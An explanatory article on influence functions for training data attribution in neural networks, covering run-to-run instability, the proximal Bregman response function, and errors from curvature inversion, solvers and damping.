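- TracIn multiplies the gradients of a training example and a test example at several points during training and adds up the results. They also tested an idealised version that follows every training step.
- Representer point selection compares the two examples by their activations in the last hidden layer.
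- Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos take the dot product and the cosine similarity of the two gradients at the end of training.

For each test example, they scored every training example with two networks that differed only in their random initialisation, the order of the training data or the batch size, and then correlated the two sets of scores. The MNIST results, as average Spearman correlations, were as follows:

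| Method | Different initialisation | Different data order | Different batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| TracIn | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Representer point selection | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

A second training run gave an almost unrelated ranking under both influence functions and retraining. The top of the influence ranking was more stable than the rest. The top tenths from the two networks shared 26% to 33% of their examples, depending on what changed, compared with the 10% expected by chance. For retraining on CoMNIST, the overlap was only 10% to 13%.

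The tasks may exaggerate the problem. The networks were 95% to 100% accurate, so most test losses were probably close to zero and removing one example changed them little. But *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) also found that noise often exceeded the effect of a single example. It used even smaller training sets, with 150 MNIST digits or 500 CIFAR-10 images, and tested for each pair of training and test examples whether the average retraining effect differed from zero. When the initialisation varied, the average p-value was 0.33 on MNIST and 0.69 on CIFAR-10, so a typical pair had no detectable effect. When only the batches varied, it was 0.49 on CIFAR-10 but 0.025 on MNIST. Data order may therefore matter less on some tasks than the table suggests.

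Influence rankings can change between training runs and still agree with retraining within each run. Each network could have its own influential examples, and an influence function could identify them correctly. When Basu and colleagues trained the small MNIST network and LeNet from different initialisations, the correlation between scores and retraining effects varied little. However, they retrained from a warm start, which removes much of the randomness of a cold start.

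K and Søgaard concluded that leave-one-out retraining is not a suitable gold standard because it is unstable and treats influence as a fixed relation between two examples. If two training examples are redundant with each other, removing either one barely moves the decision boundary, but removing both can move it far. In a deep network, an example's effect also depends on the model's state when training reaches it. Removing the example changes every later state, so the final difference in loss includes much more than that example's own contribution.

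Removing one training example changes almost nothing when another example has the same effect on the model. This result correctly describes what would have happened without that one example. It is misleading only as a measure of how much the model relied on that kind of data, so the objection about duplicates applies only to that use.

To reduce the instability, K and Søgaard averaged the scores over 20 networks and compared the averages from two separate sets of 20. The methods that need no Hessian became more stable, but the Spearman correlation for influence functions stayed at about zero. For leave-one-out retraining on MNIST, the correlation rose only from 0.05 to 0.13.

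They also proposed replacing the retraining test with one that has a known answer. They put a small trigger pattern on 100 training 0s, relabelled these images as 1s, and checked whether each method scored them as the main influence on test images with the same trigger. When they averaged each method's scores over 20 networks, every method passed on MNIST, but only Grad-Cos and the two versions of TracIn passed on CoMNIST. Representer point selection failed there even though its rankings were among the most stable, so stable rankings can still be inaccurate. The test is also narrow, because finding a large group of planted examples with a strong shared effect is easier than ranking ordinary examples one by one.

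### Which sensitivities other researchers have confirmed

The benefit of weight decay has the most support. Epifano and colleagues found it again on Iris, even when they retrained only the last layer, and Bae and colleagues found that the gap between influence functions and retraining narrowed as they increased weight decay in a fully connected MNIST network. The apparent reversal on CIFAR-10 remains unexplained.

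Basu and colleagues, Epifano and colleagues, and Bae and colleagues all found poor agreement with retraining in some larger image networks. Those comparisons changed the architecture along with the size, so they can't isolate the effect of depth or width. When Bae and colleagues varied depth and width separately in a fully connected network, they found no strong relationship with depth, and the error of the first-order approximation fell as the network became wider. They measured distances between network outputs, not rank correlations, so their result does not directly contradict the fall from 0.82 to 0.56. It is evidence against the explanation that wider networks have a larger approximation error.

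The evidence that agreement varies between test examples comes mainly from experiments by Basu and colleagues, although their samples were large enough to rule out chance. Two independent groups found evidence of instability between runs, but they disagree about how much the order of the data contributes.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) also used the LDS in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*. They varied the settings of several attribution methods and found that the best choices changed with the dataset and model. Scores from a network after five epochs of training worked best on MNIST but did poorly for a ResNet-9 on two classes of CIFAR-10. In some cases, longer training lowered the LDS. The paper leaves this as an open question, because the derivation of influence functions assumes that training has converged, which would suggest the opposite.

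## How the usual calculation answers a different question

Weight decay, network size and the choice of test example affect how badly influence rankings fail, but they don't explain the failure. Bae and colleagues looked for an explanation by inserting four intermediate calculations between cold-start retraining and a practical influence estimate. Each calculation changes one thing from the one before it, so the difference between their results shows how much that change matters.

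In the table, R is the average training loss, z is the removed example, n is the number of training examples and λ is the damping constant. Training starts at θ₀ and stops at θₛ. From the fourth row onwards, the training loss is replaced by D, a penalty for changing the model's predictions.

| Calculation | Objective | Starting point | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | R(θ) − L(z, θ)/n | θ₀ | – |
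| Warm start | R(θ) − L(z, θ)/n | θₛ | Warm-start gap |
| Warm start with damping | R(θ) − L(z, θ)/n + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖² | θₛ | Proximity gap |
| PBRF | D(θ) − L(z, θ)/n + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖² | θₛ | Non-convergence gap |
| Linearised PBRF | The PBRF objective with a linear network and a quadratic loss | θₛ | Linearisation error |
| Influence estimate | An approximate solution of the linearised objective | – | Solver error |

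Bae and colleagues call the first three differences gaps because they change the quantity the calculation is meant to predict. Only the last two are errors in predicting that quantity.

### The warm-start gap

The first step fails because it assumes the training loss has only one minimum. A two-parameter model with squared-error loss shows the consequences. Fitting example A requires θ₁ + θ₂ = 2, and fitting example B requires θ₁ = 2. Only (2, 0) satisfies both, so gradient descent ends there from any starting point.

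Without B, every point on the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 fits the remaining data perfectly. Gradient descent from (0, 0) raises both parameters equally, because A's loss depends only on their sum, and stops at (1, 1). A warm start from (2, 0) stays there because that point is already on the line. B's influence score is also zero for every test example, because the trained model fits B exactly, so B's gradient is zero.

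Yet on a test example that requires θ₁ = 2, leaving B out from the beginning raises the loss ½(θ₁ − 2)² from 0 to 0.5. Leaving out A instead changes nothing, because gradient descent from (0, 0) still ends at (2, 0). The ranking is therefore wrong as well, since A and B both have a score of zero.

A more accurate Hessian would not help, because this model has already converged on the full data with a positive-definite Hessian, as the derivation requires. As long as B has any positive weight, (2, 0) remains the only minimum and the formula is exact. The other minima appear only when B's weight reaches zero.

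The cold-start effect also depends on where training begins. Gradient descent started at (1, −1) ends at (2, 0) with or without B, so B has no effect. In general, gradient descent on a quadratic loss with many minima ends at the minimum nearest its starting point. An influence function does not show which minimum a fresh training run would reach.

### Damping and unfinished training

The second step concerns damping, which amounts to a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖² on moving the weights. The penalty restricts movement more in flat directions than in steep ones, so it can change the ranking. Bae and colleagues compare it to early stopping, which has a similar effect on quadratic losses, so the damped score roughly describes a warm start stopped after a limited number of steps.

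The third step deals with training that stops before the gradient reaches zero. The change from retraining then includes the effect of training for longer as well as the effect of the deletion. Suppose the one-parameter model fitted to 1, 2 and 6 stops training at θ = 2.5, short of the mean of 3. Deleting the 2 and continuing to train moves θ to 3.5, a change of +1. Continuing to train on all three numbers would have moved θ to 3, so half of the change comes from the extra training.

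In a large network, the extra training can change a test image's loss much more than the deletion does. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet model for two more epochs on all the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, about a quarter of its original value, even though the model's top-five accuracy rose by only 0.034 percentage points. Their network wasn't unusually undertrained, since its gradient norm was 20.18, compared with 15.89 for a standard pretrained ResNet-50.

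### The proximal Bregman response function

To take out the effect of longer training, Bae and colleagues replaced the training loss with an objective that the trained model already minimises, wherever training happened to stop. The result is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Writing f(θ, x) for the network's output on input x, the PBRF for removing z is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

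The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training set. The second rewards a higher loss on z, and the third keeps the weights close to θₛ. Without the second term, the minimum is at θₛ.

Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, the vertical distance between a convex function and its tangent. Here the function is the loss on example i as a function of the output y, and the tangent touches it at the trained model's output yₛ:

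Dᵢ(y, yₛ) = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yₛ) − ∇Lᵢ(yₛ)ᵀ(y − yₛ)

The divergence is zero at yₛ and never negative. For the squared error ½(y − t)², it equals ½(y − yₛ)², which doesn't depend on the label t. The label also drops out for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, where the divergence compares the new predicted probabilities with the old ones. The first term therefore amounts to training the network on its own earlier predictions.

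The sum in the first term includes z itself, and its Lᵢ(y) cancels the loss that the second term subtracts. This leaves only a constant push on z's output in the direction that raises its loss, with a strength set by the gradient at yₛ. The push is zero if the model already fits z perfectly. In the two-parameter model, the PBRF for removing B is therefore (2, 0), the same as the warm start. In the one-parameter model stopped at 2.5, with no damping, the PBRF for removing the 2 is 2.75. This change of +0.25 is half the +0.5 difference between continuing to train without the 2 and with it, because the model at 2.5 is closer to the 2 than it would be at the mean, so the 2 pulls on it less.

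Differentiating the PBRF at θₛ gives a formula much like the original one:

predicted change in θ = (1/n) (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θₛ)

Here I is the identity matrix and G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, the average over training examples of Jᵀ H_y J. J contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, and H_y contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. The full Hessian has another term, from the curvature of the network, but in the PBRF that term vanishes because the divergence has zero gradient at yₛ. G has no negative eigenvalues as long as the loss is convex in the outputs, so the inverse exists for any positive λ.

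Researchers already used G as a convenient substitute for the Hessian, but for the PBRF, G is the correct matrix. *Steering by Influence* (2026), a paper on controlling language models, describes the damped Gauss-Newton score as the exact influence for a different object. The formula still does not account for any curvature in the path from θₛ to the PBRF, which causes linearisation error. Computing the inverse only approximately adds solver error.

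### How large the gaps were

Bae and colleagues ran every calculation in the chain for each of their 20 random deletions. The cold start used the same initial parameters as the original run and, for the length of that run, the same order of batches. It then trained for another 50% of that length. The warm starts and the PBRF started from θₛ and got the same extra training. Each gap is the distance between the outputs of two neighbouring results in the chain, averaged over the training set.

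| Network and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.43 | 5.39 | 3.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.40 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| VGG13, MNIST | 7.39 | 4.87 | 8.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
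| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

For logistic regression, all five differences were zero to three decimal places. In the image classifiers, the first three differences made up almost all of the total. The two-layer transformer, a small language model trained for ten epochs, is a partial exception because its linearisation error was about a sixth of its proximity gap.

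The size of each distance does not measure how much it contributes to the loss of rank agreement. If longer training shifts the outputs in the same way after every deletion, it adds a large distance to each retraining run but may not change the order of the retraining effects. It changes the order only if it moves the model to parameters where the gradients are noticeably different, so that each deletion has a different effect there.

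Bae and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment. They continued training each network twice, once on all the data and once without the chosen example, and added the difference between the two sets of parameters to θₛ. This removes most of the effect of longer training but still measures the effect of actually deleting the example. Across four fully connected networks, the average Spearman correlation with influence scores was 0.26 for an ordinary warm start and 0.60 for this two-stage version. On MNIST, it rose from −0.14 to 0.53. Unfinished training therefore seems to account for a good part of the poor correlation in warm-start tests, at least in small networks. The average correlation with the PBRF was 0.81.

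### Rank agreement with each target

Bae and colleagues also computed Spearman correlations between the influence scores and the changes in test loss under three of the targets. All five networks were image classifiers trained on a tenth of MNIST.

| Network | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
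| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The average correlations are −0.02 for cold starts, 0.15 for warm starts and 0.81 for the PBRF. An appendix gives the fully connected network's correlation with the PBRF as 0.91 instead of 0.99, but this makes little difference to the comparison.

The appendix specifies 20 deletions for all experiments and no separate number for these correlations, so each was presumably computed from 20 values. With 20 values, correlations between unrelated rankings would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.23. Among ten such correlations, at least one would be as extreme as VGG13's −0.51 about one time in five. LeNet's correlation of 0.52 with the PBRF has an approximate 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.78, so the agreement could be anywhere from slight to good, and it isn't clearly better than the 0.25 for a warm start. The difference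 for ResNet-20, 0.09 against 0.76, is much harder to attribute to chance.

The gap sizes fit this pattern reasonably well. After the warm-start gap, very little distance remained for AlexNet and the fully connected network, which had the two highest warm-start correlations. VGG13 had the most distance remaining and the lowest correlation. With five networks this is only suggestive, but one would expect it if the proximity and non-convergence gaps disturb the ranking.

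Some of the improvement from the warm start to the PBRF may come from less noise in the measurement. At θₛ, the gradient of the divergence is zero for each training example separately, so drawing the examples in random batches hardly disturbs the parameters. In ordinary retraining, the gradients of individual examples usually aren't zero, even where their average is, so each random batch moves the parameters slightly differently. Bae and colleagues also computed the PBRF with a tenth of the original learning rate. The table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from a better-matched target and how much from less noise.

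### Whether the starting point matters in practice

Basu and colleagues had compared cold-start and warm-start retraining and found little difference. The two produced similar parameters, and the influence scores correlated about equally well with both. They concluded that a warm start approximates retraining from scratch well. Bae and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since the warm-start gap was often the largest of the five gaps.

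The correlations conflict less than the distances do. For LeNet, the difference between 0.12 and 0.25 is not meaningful with 20 deletions, and AlexNet is the only network where the warm start was clearly better than the cold start. Even similar correlations would not prove that the two procedures agree, because two sets of retraining effects that each have a correlation of 0.5 with the influence scores can have any correlation from −0.5 to 1 with each other.

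The experiments also differed in ways that affect the gap between cold and warm starts. Bae and colleagues argue that earlier tests used strong regularisation or trained to convergence, both of which narrow it. Their own fully connected classifier had no weight decay. They also deleted random examples, whereas Basu and colleagues mostly deleted the highest-scoring ones, whose larger effects are more likely to persist when the starting point changes. The finding that starting points don't matter probably holds for well-regularised networks and strongly influential examples, but there is little reason to think it holds more widely.

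### What changes each gap

Bae and colleagues then varied one setting at a time in the fully connected MNIST network, which had two hidden layers of 1,024 units. The width and depth results already described come from this experiment, which covered widths from 16 to 8,192 units and depths from 1 to 15 layers. As expected, training for longer, up to 9,000 epochs, reduced the non-convergence gap.

Stronger weight decay reduced all five differences. It makes the loss more like a strictly convex one, with a single minimum and an easily inverted Hessian, so several of the failed assumptions come closer to holding.

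Removing a larger share of the data sharply increased the linearisation error and widened the warm-start gap. The small linearisation errors for single deletions therefore cannot be used to predict what happens when a large group is removed.

A larger damping term λ makes the inverse easier to compute and keeps the parameters close to θₛ, which reduces the linearisation error. But it also widens the proximity gap, so the scores match the PBRF better while the PBRF moves further from undamped retraining. With extremely heavy damping, the curvature no longer matters and the scores rank examples by the dot product of their gradients, as Grad-Dot does. They would then agree with the PBRF almost perfectly, whatever their relation to retraining. A high correlation with the PBRF is therefore evidence that the calculation is accurate, but only weak evidence that λ was a sensible choice.

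### The dispute over the target

From these results Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions in neural networks accurately estimate a different quantity from the one researchers had assumed, and are not inherently fragile. This is most convincing for the non-convergence gap, since hardly anyone wants a deletion score to include the effect of extra training. It is less convincing for damping, which exists mainly to make a matrix invertible. The warm-start gap is an error for anyone who wants to know what a model would have been like if it had never seen an example. In the two-parameter model, B's score matches the PBRF exactly, but neither predicts the result of training without B from the start.

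A reader raised the same objection in the comments on *influence functions why what and how*, a LessWrong post that explains the method, asking why anyone interpreting a model should care about the PBRF when the real interest is in leave-one-out retraining. The author agreed that the local approximation loses information. For example, the scores would not show that some data had been instrumental in causing an abrupt change during training. But the author thought the scores could still indicate what kind of information a model extracts from data like the example in question.

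A commenter on another post, *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out*, published on the Alignment Forum, wrote that a model that learns an example and then unlearns it is not equivalent to one that never learned anything directly about it, which is a reason to expect the two targets to differ. The post itself accepts that influence functions are poor at predicting the effect of removing data in neural networks, and recommends using them only to form hypotheses about which changes to a dataset would change a model's behaviour. It also calls for experiments that test the scores' predictions by removing data and retraining.

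Bae and colleagues reply that the tasks people use influence functions for typically don't depend on exact retraining. They tested this by assigning random labels to 10% of the examples in a small MNIST training set and ranking all the examples by self-influence, the predicted effect of removing an example on its own loss. Checking the top 20% of the PBRF ranking found more than 80% of the mislabelled examples, and influence scores worked about as well. Checking a random 20% would find about 20% of them.

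That result supports using influence scores to clean data, but finding mislabelled examples is an easy task. They tend to have large losses and gradients, so a much simpler score might also find them, and the experiment compared influence scores only with random inspection. Self-influence also produces a single ranking for the whole training set, so the experiment doesn't test whether the scores can order training examples by their effect on a particular test example.

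The other use that Bae and colleagues name is finding influential examples. If "influential" means that removing the example would change the model a lot, the PBRF is a good substitute for retraining only if it ranks examples roughly as removal does. It apparently didn't for AlexNet. If influence scores have a correlation of 0.99 with the PBRF and −0.08 with cold-start retraining on the same deletions, the correlation between the PBRF and cold-start retraining must be between about −0.22 and 0.06.

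But a different target can't fully explain correlations near zero. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.25 to 0.6 on CIFAR-10, which shows that influence scores contain information about models trained from scratch. Some of the near-zero cold-start values in Bae and colleagues' table probably reflect noise in measuring single deletions, as well as the difference between the PBRF and retraining.

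Later work has widely adopted the PBRF without settling the dispute. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses it for networks that process graphs. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a way to formulate influence functions without unrealistic assumptions. This is accurate, but the PBRF avoids those assumptions by changing what the scores predict. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) checked their calculations against the PBRF but acknowledged that they had not examined how well it captures the training phenomena they wanted to understand. For instance, they expected it to miss global rearrangements of a model's internal representations. According to *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026), there is still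 no universal consensus on how to interpret influence functions in neural networks.

The PBRF is less controversial as a benchmark for the calculation itself. A low correlation with retraining can have many causes, so a developer cannot easily tell from it whether a new way of inverting the curvature is better than the old one. The PBRF uses the same damping and starting point as the influence score, so a mismatch between the two can only come from the linearisation or the inversion.

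## Errors in inverting the curvature

An influence score requires the inverse of the Hessian, which researchers cannot compute exactly for a large network. The Hessian of Basu and colleagues' ImageNet network has 25.5 million rows and as many columns. At four bytes per entry, it would fill about 2,600 terabytes.

Computing the score requires only the product of H⁻¹ and one gradient. Multiplying H by a vector takes about as much compute as a few gradient evaluations and doesn't require storing H. An iterative solver can use a series of these products to compute H⁻¹v for a given vector v. Researchers usually take v to be the test gradient, solve once per test example, and then take the dot product of the solution with every training gradient. An error in that solution therefore affects the scores of all the training examples for that test example.

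### Flat directions and negative curvature

The eigenvalues of a network's Hessian cause more trouble for inversion than its size does. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, cite earlier measurements showing that most of these eigenvalues cluster near zero. They become very large when the Hessian is inverted, so small errors in the curvature become large errors in the influence score.

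Some eigenvalues are also well below zero. The smallest was about −5 in Schioppa and colleagues' ResNet experiments, though at least some of these started from partly trained networks, and a fully trained one might have less negative curvature. The regularisation was around 10⁻⁴, which is far too small to offset an eigenvalue of −5. Making every eigenvalue positive would take a damping constant λ above 5. With λ = 5.1, the inverse would multiply a gradient by about 0.2 in a flat direction and by 10 in the most negative one. The scores would then depend heavily on a direction in which the network isn't at a minimum, and the inverse would scale all nearly flat directions by almost the same amount.

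### Why non-convexity alone is not fatal

The usual derivation assumes a convex loss, but Schioppa and colleagues prove a theorem that requires only a smooth loss and a Hessian with no zero eigenvalues at the trained parameters θ̂. If one training example gets a small extra weight ε, there is exactly one point Θ(ε) near θ̂ where the gradient of the reweighted loss equals the gradient of the original loss at θ̂. This point moves smoothly as ε changes, and its derivative at ε = 0 is −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂), the same as in the convex case.

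If the gradient is zero at θ̂, it is also zero at Θ(ε). If θ̂ is a local minimum, so is Θ(ε) for small enough ε. The theorem also covers training that stops early, because it holds the gradient fixed instead of requiring it to be zero. In the one-parameter model that stopped at 2.5, the gradient was −0.5. Once the 2 is removed, the gradient is −0.5 at 2.75, which is also the PBRF.

But the theorem guarantees only that such a point exists for small ε. −1/n may not be small enough, and Schioppa and colleagues stress that retraining might not end at that point. Retraining can even move the parameters opposite to the prediction. Suppose a model with the loss −½θ² sits at θ = 0, a stationary point but not a minimum. Adding a small term εθ to the loss moves the stationary point to θ = ε, exactly as the formula predicts. But for positive ε, gradient descent from 0 steps towards negative values and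 keeps going. So in a direction of negative curvature, even an exact inverse gives the wrong sign for the effect of training.

### How damping changes a ranking

Even when all the eigenvalues are positive, the amount of damping can decide which example ranks first. Suppose a model has two parameter directions with curvatures 1 and 0.001, and the test gradient is (1, 1). Training example A has the gradient (1, 0), so it pulls only in the steep direction. Example B has the gradient (0, 0.05), a much weaker pull in the flat direction. Leaving out the common factor 1/n, their influence scores are:

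| Damping λ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50.00 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 25.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The order reverses when λ reaches about 0.05. Adding 0.1 to a curvature of 1 hardly changes A's score, but adding it to a curvature of 0.001 makes the flat direction look about a hundred times steeper.

Either ranking of A and B can be correct, because each λ corresponds to a different amount of movement away from the trained parameters. B has the larger effect if retraining runs long enough to move the parameters far along the flat direction, and A has the larger effect if retraining stops early. An unsuitable λ can therefore give a poor ranking even when the solver makes no error.

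### Iterative solvers

Koh and Liang's stochastic approximation, LiSSA, is based on the geometric series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, which holds for any a between 0 and 2. A similar series gives the inverse of a matrix whose eigenvalues are all in that range, so LiSSA multiplies the damped Hessian by a small step size α to bring them into it. Starting from x = 0, it repeats the update

x ← x − α(H + λI)x + αv

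until x settles at (H + λI)⁻¹v. Each update estimates Hx from a random batch of training examples, and LiSSA can average several runs to reduce the resulting noise.

Steep directions converge faster than flat ones. In the two-direction model with λ = 0.001 and α = 0.5, the steep direction is 94% of the way to its final value after four updates, while the flat one needs about 2,300 to reach 90%. Stopping after 20 updates gives scores of 1.00 for A and 0.50 for B, the reverse of the correct order for that λ. B overtakes A only at the 41st update. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues show that stopping after J updates acts roughly like adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. With J = 20, this adds 0.1, so the scores are close to those in the last row of the table.

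Negative eigenvalues are worse for LiSSA than flat directions. With an eigenvalue of −5 and α = 0.01, the component of x along its eigenvector grows by 5% at every update, or by a factor of about 10²¹ over a thousand updates.

Conjugate gradient minimises ½xᵀHx − vᵀx over x. It chooses each search direction so that a new step doesn't undo the progress of earlier ones, and it often takes far fewer steps than LiSSA. However, it works poorly with the noise from random batches, so each step normally needs a pass through all the training data. It also requires H to be positive definite. If H has a negative eigenvalue, the function has no lower bound.

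The conjugate residual method minimizes the size of the residual, Hx − v, which still makes sense when H has negative eigenvalues. But even an accurate solution can have the wrong sign along the corresponding eigenvectors.

### Simplifying the curvature matrix

Other methods change the matrix to make it easier to invert. Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix G removes the negative eigenvalues. G leaves out a part of the Hessian that is proportional to the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, so the omitted part is small when the network fits its training data well.

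G still has many flat directions. It can have at most as many non-zero eigenvalues as the number of training examples times the number of outputs. One of Wang, Nguyen and colleagues' MNIST networks has about 567,000 parameters, 6,144 training images and ten outputs. At most 61,440 of G's eigenvalues can therefore be non-zero, so at least 89% are exactly zero before damping.

Kronecker-factored methods make G small enough to store and invert. KFAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) works in three steps:

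1. It ignores the interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix for each layer.
2. Within a layer, the gradient for one example is the product of the layer's inputs, a, and the gradients at its outputs, s. KFAC treats a and s as independent, so it can replace the block with a Kronecker product of two small matrices, the average of aaᵀ and the average of ssᵀ.
3. It inverts the block by decomposing the two small matrices into their eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

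For a layer with 512 inputs and 256 outputs, the full block has about 17 billion entries, while the two small matrices together have about 330,000. The decomposition also needs to be done only once per model, however many test examples there are.

The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and two training examples have (a, s) = (2, 0) and (0, 2). The product of a and s is zero for both, so the true curvature is zero. KFAC multiplies the average of a², which is 2, by the average of s², also 2, and so estimates a curvature of 4 in a direction that is actually flat.

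EKFAC keeps KFAC's eigenvectors but replaces each eigenvalue with the measured average squared gradient along that eigenvector. This would fix the one-weight example, but it doesn't correct the eigenvectors or restore the interactions between layers. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* points out that such structural errors remain even with unlimited data for fitting the approximation. Convolutional layers need two further assumptions about how gradients vary across an image.

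Arnoldi projection repeatedly multiplies vectors by the Hessian to find the directions whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, and keeps only those. Schioppa and colleagues justify this by noting that if some directions have zero curvature, one can hold the parameters fixed along them and apply their theorem to the rest. For their experiments on correcting wrong predictions, they kept 32 directions from 64 iterations, which took up to two hours. They could then score the data in a few minutes.

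However, projection discards nearly flat directions along with the perfectly flat ones. In the two-direction model, keeping only the steep direction would reduce B's score to zero, whereas exact inversion without damping gives 50.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether low-curvature directions matter for predicting retraining. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, they restricted the solution to directions with eigenvalues above a threshold, which they lowered in stages from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁵. Keeping only the steep directions clearly reduced the LDS. The LDS kept rising as the solver made progress in flatter directions, even after the steep ones had converged. This is evidence against discarding low-curvature directions, at least in these fully connected networks.

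### What changing the solver did

Schioppa and colleagues found that whether influence scores had any predictive value could depend on the solver. They used BERT, a language model, on a sentence-classification task and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. They continued training each model while subtracting a hundredth of one training example's loss at every step, and compared this with ordinary continued training on the same batches. They calculated each Pearson correlation between the scores and the changes in loss over 512 pairs of training and test examples.

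With conjugate gradient, the correlations always fluctuated around zero. With conjugate residual, the correlation for BERT was high after a few steps but faded with further training, and the ResNet's was never especially high. Schioppa and colleagues therefore recommend conjugate residual for deep networks, and warn that solver failure can be mistaken for a failure of influence functions.

The experiment tested a small change in one example's weight over a short stretch of training, so it doesn't show that conjugate residual would fix poor results in a leave-one-out test. The failure of conjugate gradient also can't explain the low correlations that Basu and colleagues found in large image networks, because they used a stochastic LiSSA-type solver for those networks.

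Basu and colleagues tested that type of solver on Iris, where they could also invert the Hessian exactly. The stochastic solver gave only a marginally lower Spearman correlation than exact inversion, although the gap was larger in deeper networks. Even exact inversion gave a correlation of only 0.508 for the small network without weight decay, so most of the mismatch there had another cause. But a solver that works on a tiny network may do much worse on a ResNet-50, where its settings are harder to choose and there is no exact answer to compare against.

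### A test with better inversion

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues provide a more direct test on larger networks. Their algorithm, ASTRA, uses EKFAC to speed up the iterative solver. Writing P for EKFAC's approximation of G, its update is

x ← x − α(P + λI)⁻¹[(G + λI)x − v]

The term in brackets measures how far the current x is from solving the equation, and the factor in front rescales that error so that flat directions converge almost as quickly as steep ones. If x starts at zero and α = 1, the first update gives exactly the EKFAC answer. Later updates correct that answer using products with G itself, estimated from random batches.

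ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 updates and worked with the same step size in all four settings used to compare it with the plain solver. The plain solver made slower progress, and its best step size varied from 0.01 to 1.

A comparison of ASTRA with EKFAC covered seven settings: two small regression tasks, four image-classification tasks and the language model GPT-2. Both methods used the same damping and the same layers, so the main difference was the accuracy of the inverse. ASTRA raised the LDS in almost every setting, and averaging the scores over several models often raised it further. The improvement was especially large for the ResNet-9, as one would expect, because EKFAC makes extra assumptions for convolutional layers.

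Inversion error is therefore one cause of low agreement, and probably a large one for EKFAC on convolutional networks. There must be other causes, since most of the variation in the retrained outputs remains unexplained even with ASTRA. On FashionMNIST, averaging over models improved agreement much more than better inversion did for a single model, and Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that randomness in training may be the main obstacle there. Averaging also helped ASTRA more than EKFAC, so an inaccurate inverse can hide the benefit of removing another source of error.

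These gains seem to conflict with Bae and colleagues' finding that solver error was close to zero in image classifiers. The two groups used different solvers and measures, which may explain the discrepancy. Bae and colleagues measured distances between outputs on the training set, and flat directions are those in which moving the parameters barely changes these outputs. A solver could make large errors in those directions that barely affect this distance but still change the loss on a test example.

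### Choosing the damping without retraining

A more accurate solver still needs a value for λ. Wang, Deng and colleagues found that raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS in one experiment with conjugate gradient. This is consistent with the evidence that flat directions matter. By default, they ran conjugate gradient for only ten steps, and stronger damping makes the equation easier to solve in so few steps. With an inexact solver, the more accurate solution may outweigh the information lost in the flat directions.

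Damping may also explain why TRAK's LDS fell as its projection dimension grew. TRAK projects gradients into a smaller random space before inverting a matrix there, and a larger space preserves more information. Wang, Deng and colleagues found that the decline came from too little damping. Once they tuned λ, larger spaces gave better results.

The obvious way to tune λ is to try several values and keep the one with the highest LDS, but that requires the retraining that influence functions are supposed to avoid. Wang, Deng and colleagues instead derived a quantity that needs only the trained model. For a test gradient g, let

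tₖ = gᵀ(F + λI)⁻ᵏ F g

where F is the average outer product of the training gradients, which serves as a stand-in for the Hessian. Their indicator is t₂ / √(t₁t₃). It lies between 0 and 1, and approaches 1 when λ is so large that the inverse treats all directions alike.

The indicator comes from a condition under which increasing the damping λ further would raise a Pearson version of the LDS. The condition compares the indicator with a second quantity that, unlike the indicator, depends on retrained models. To avoid computing that quantity, the method replaces it with 0.5 and chooses the λ for which the indicator, averaged over a set of test examples, is closest to 0.5. The theory doesn't require 0.5 specifically, but thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well.

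They tested the rule in six settings, from logistic regression on MNIST to a transformer trained on music. The chosen λ generally gave a much higher LDS than no damping and was often close to the best value. Setting λ to a fixed percentile of F's eigenvalues was less reliable, because no single percentile worked well in all six settings.

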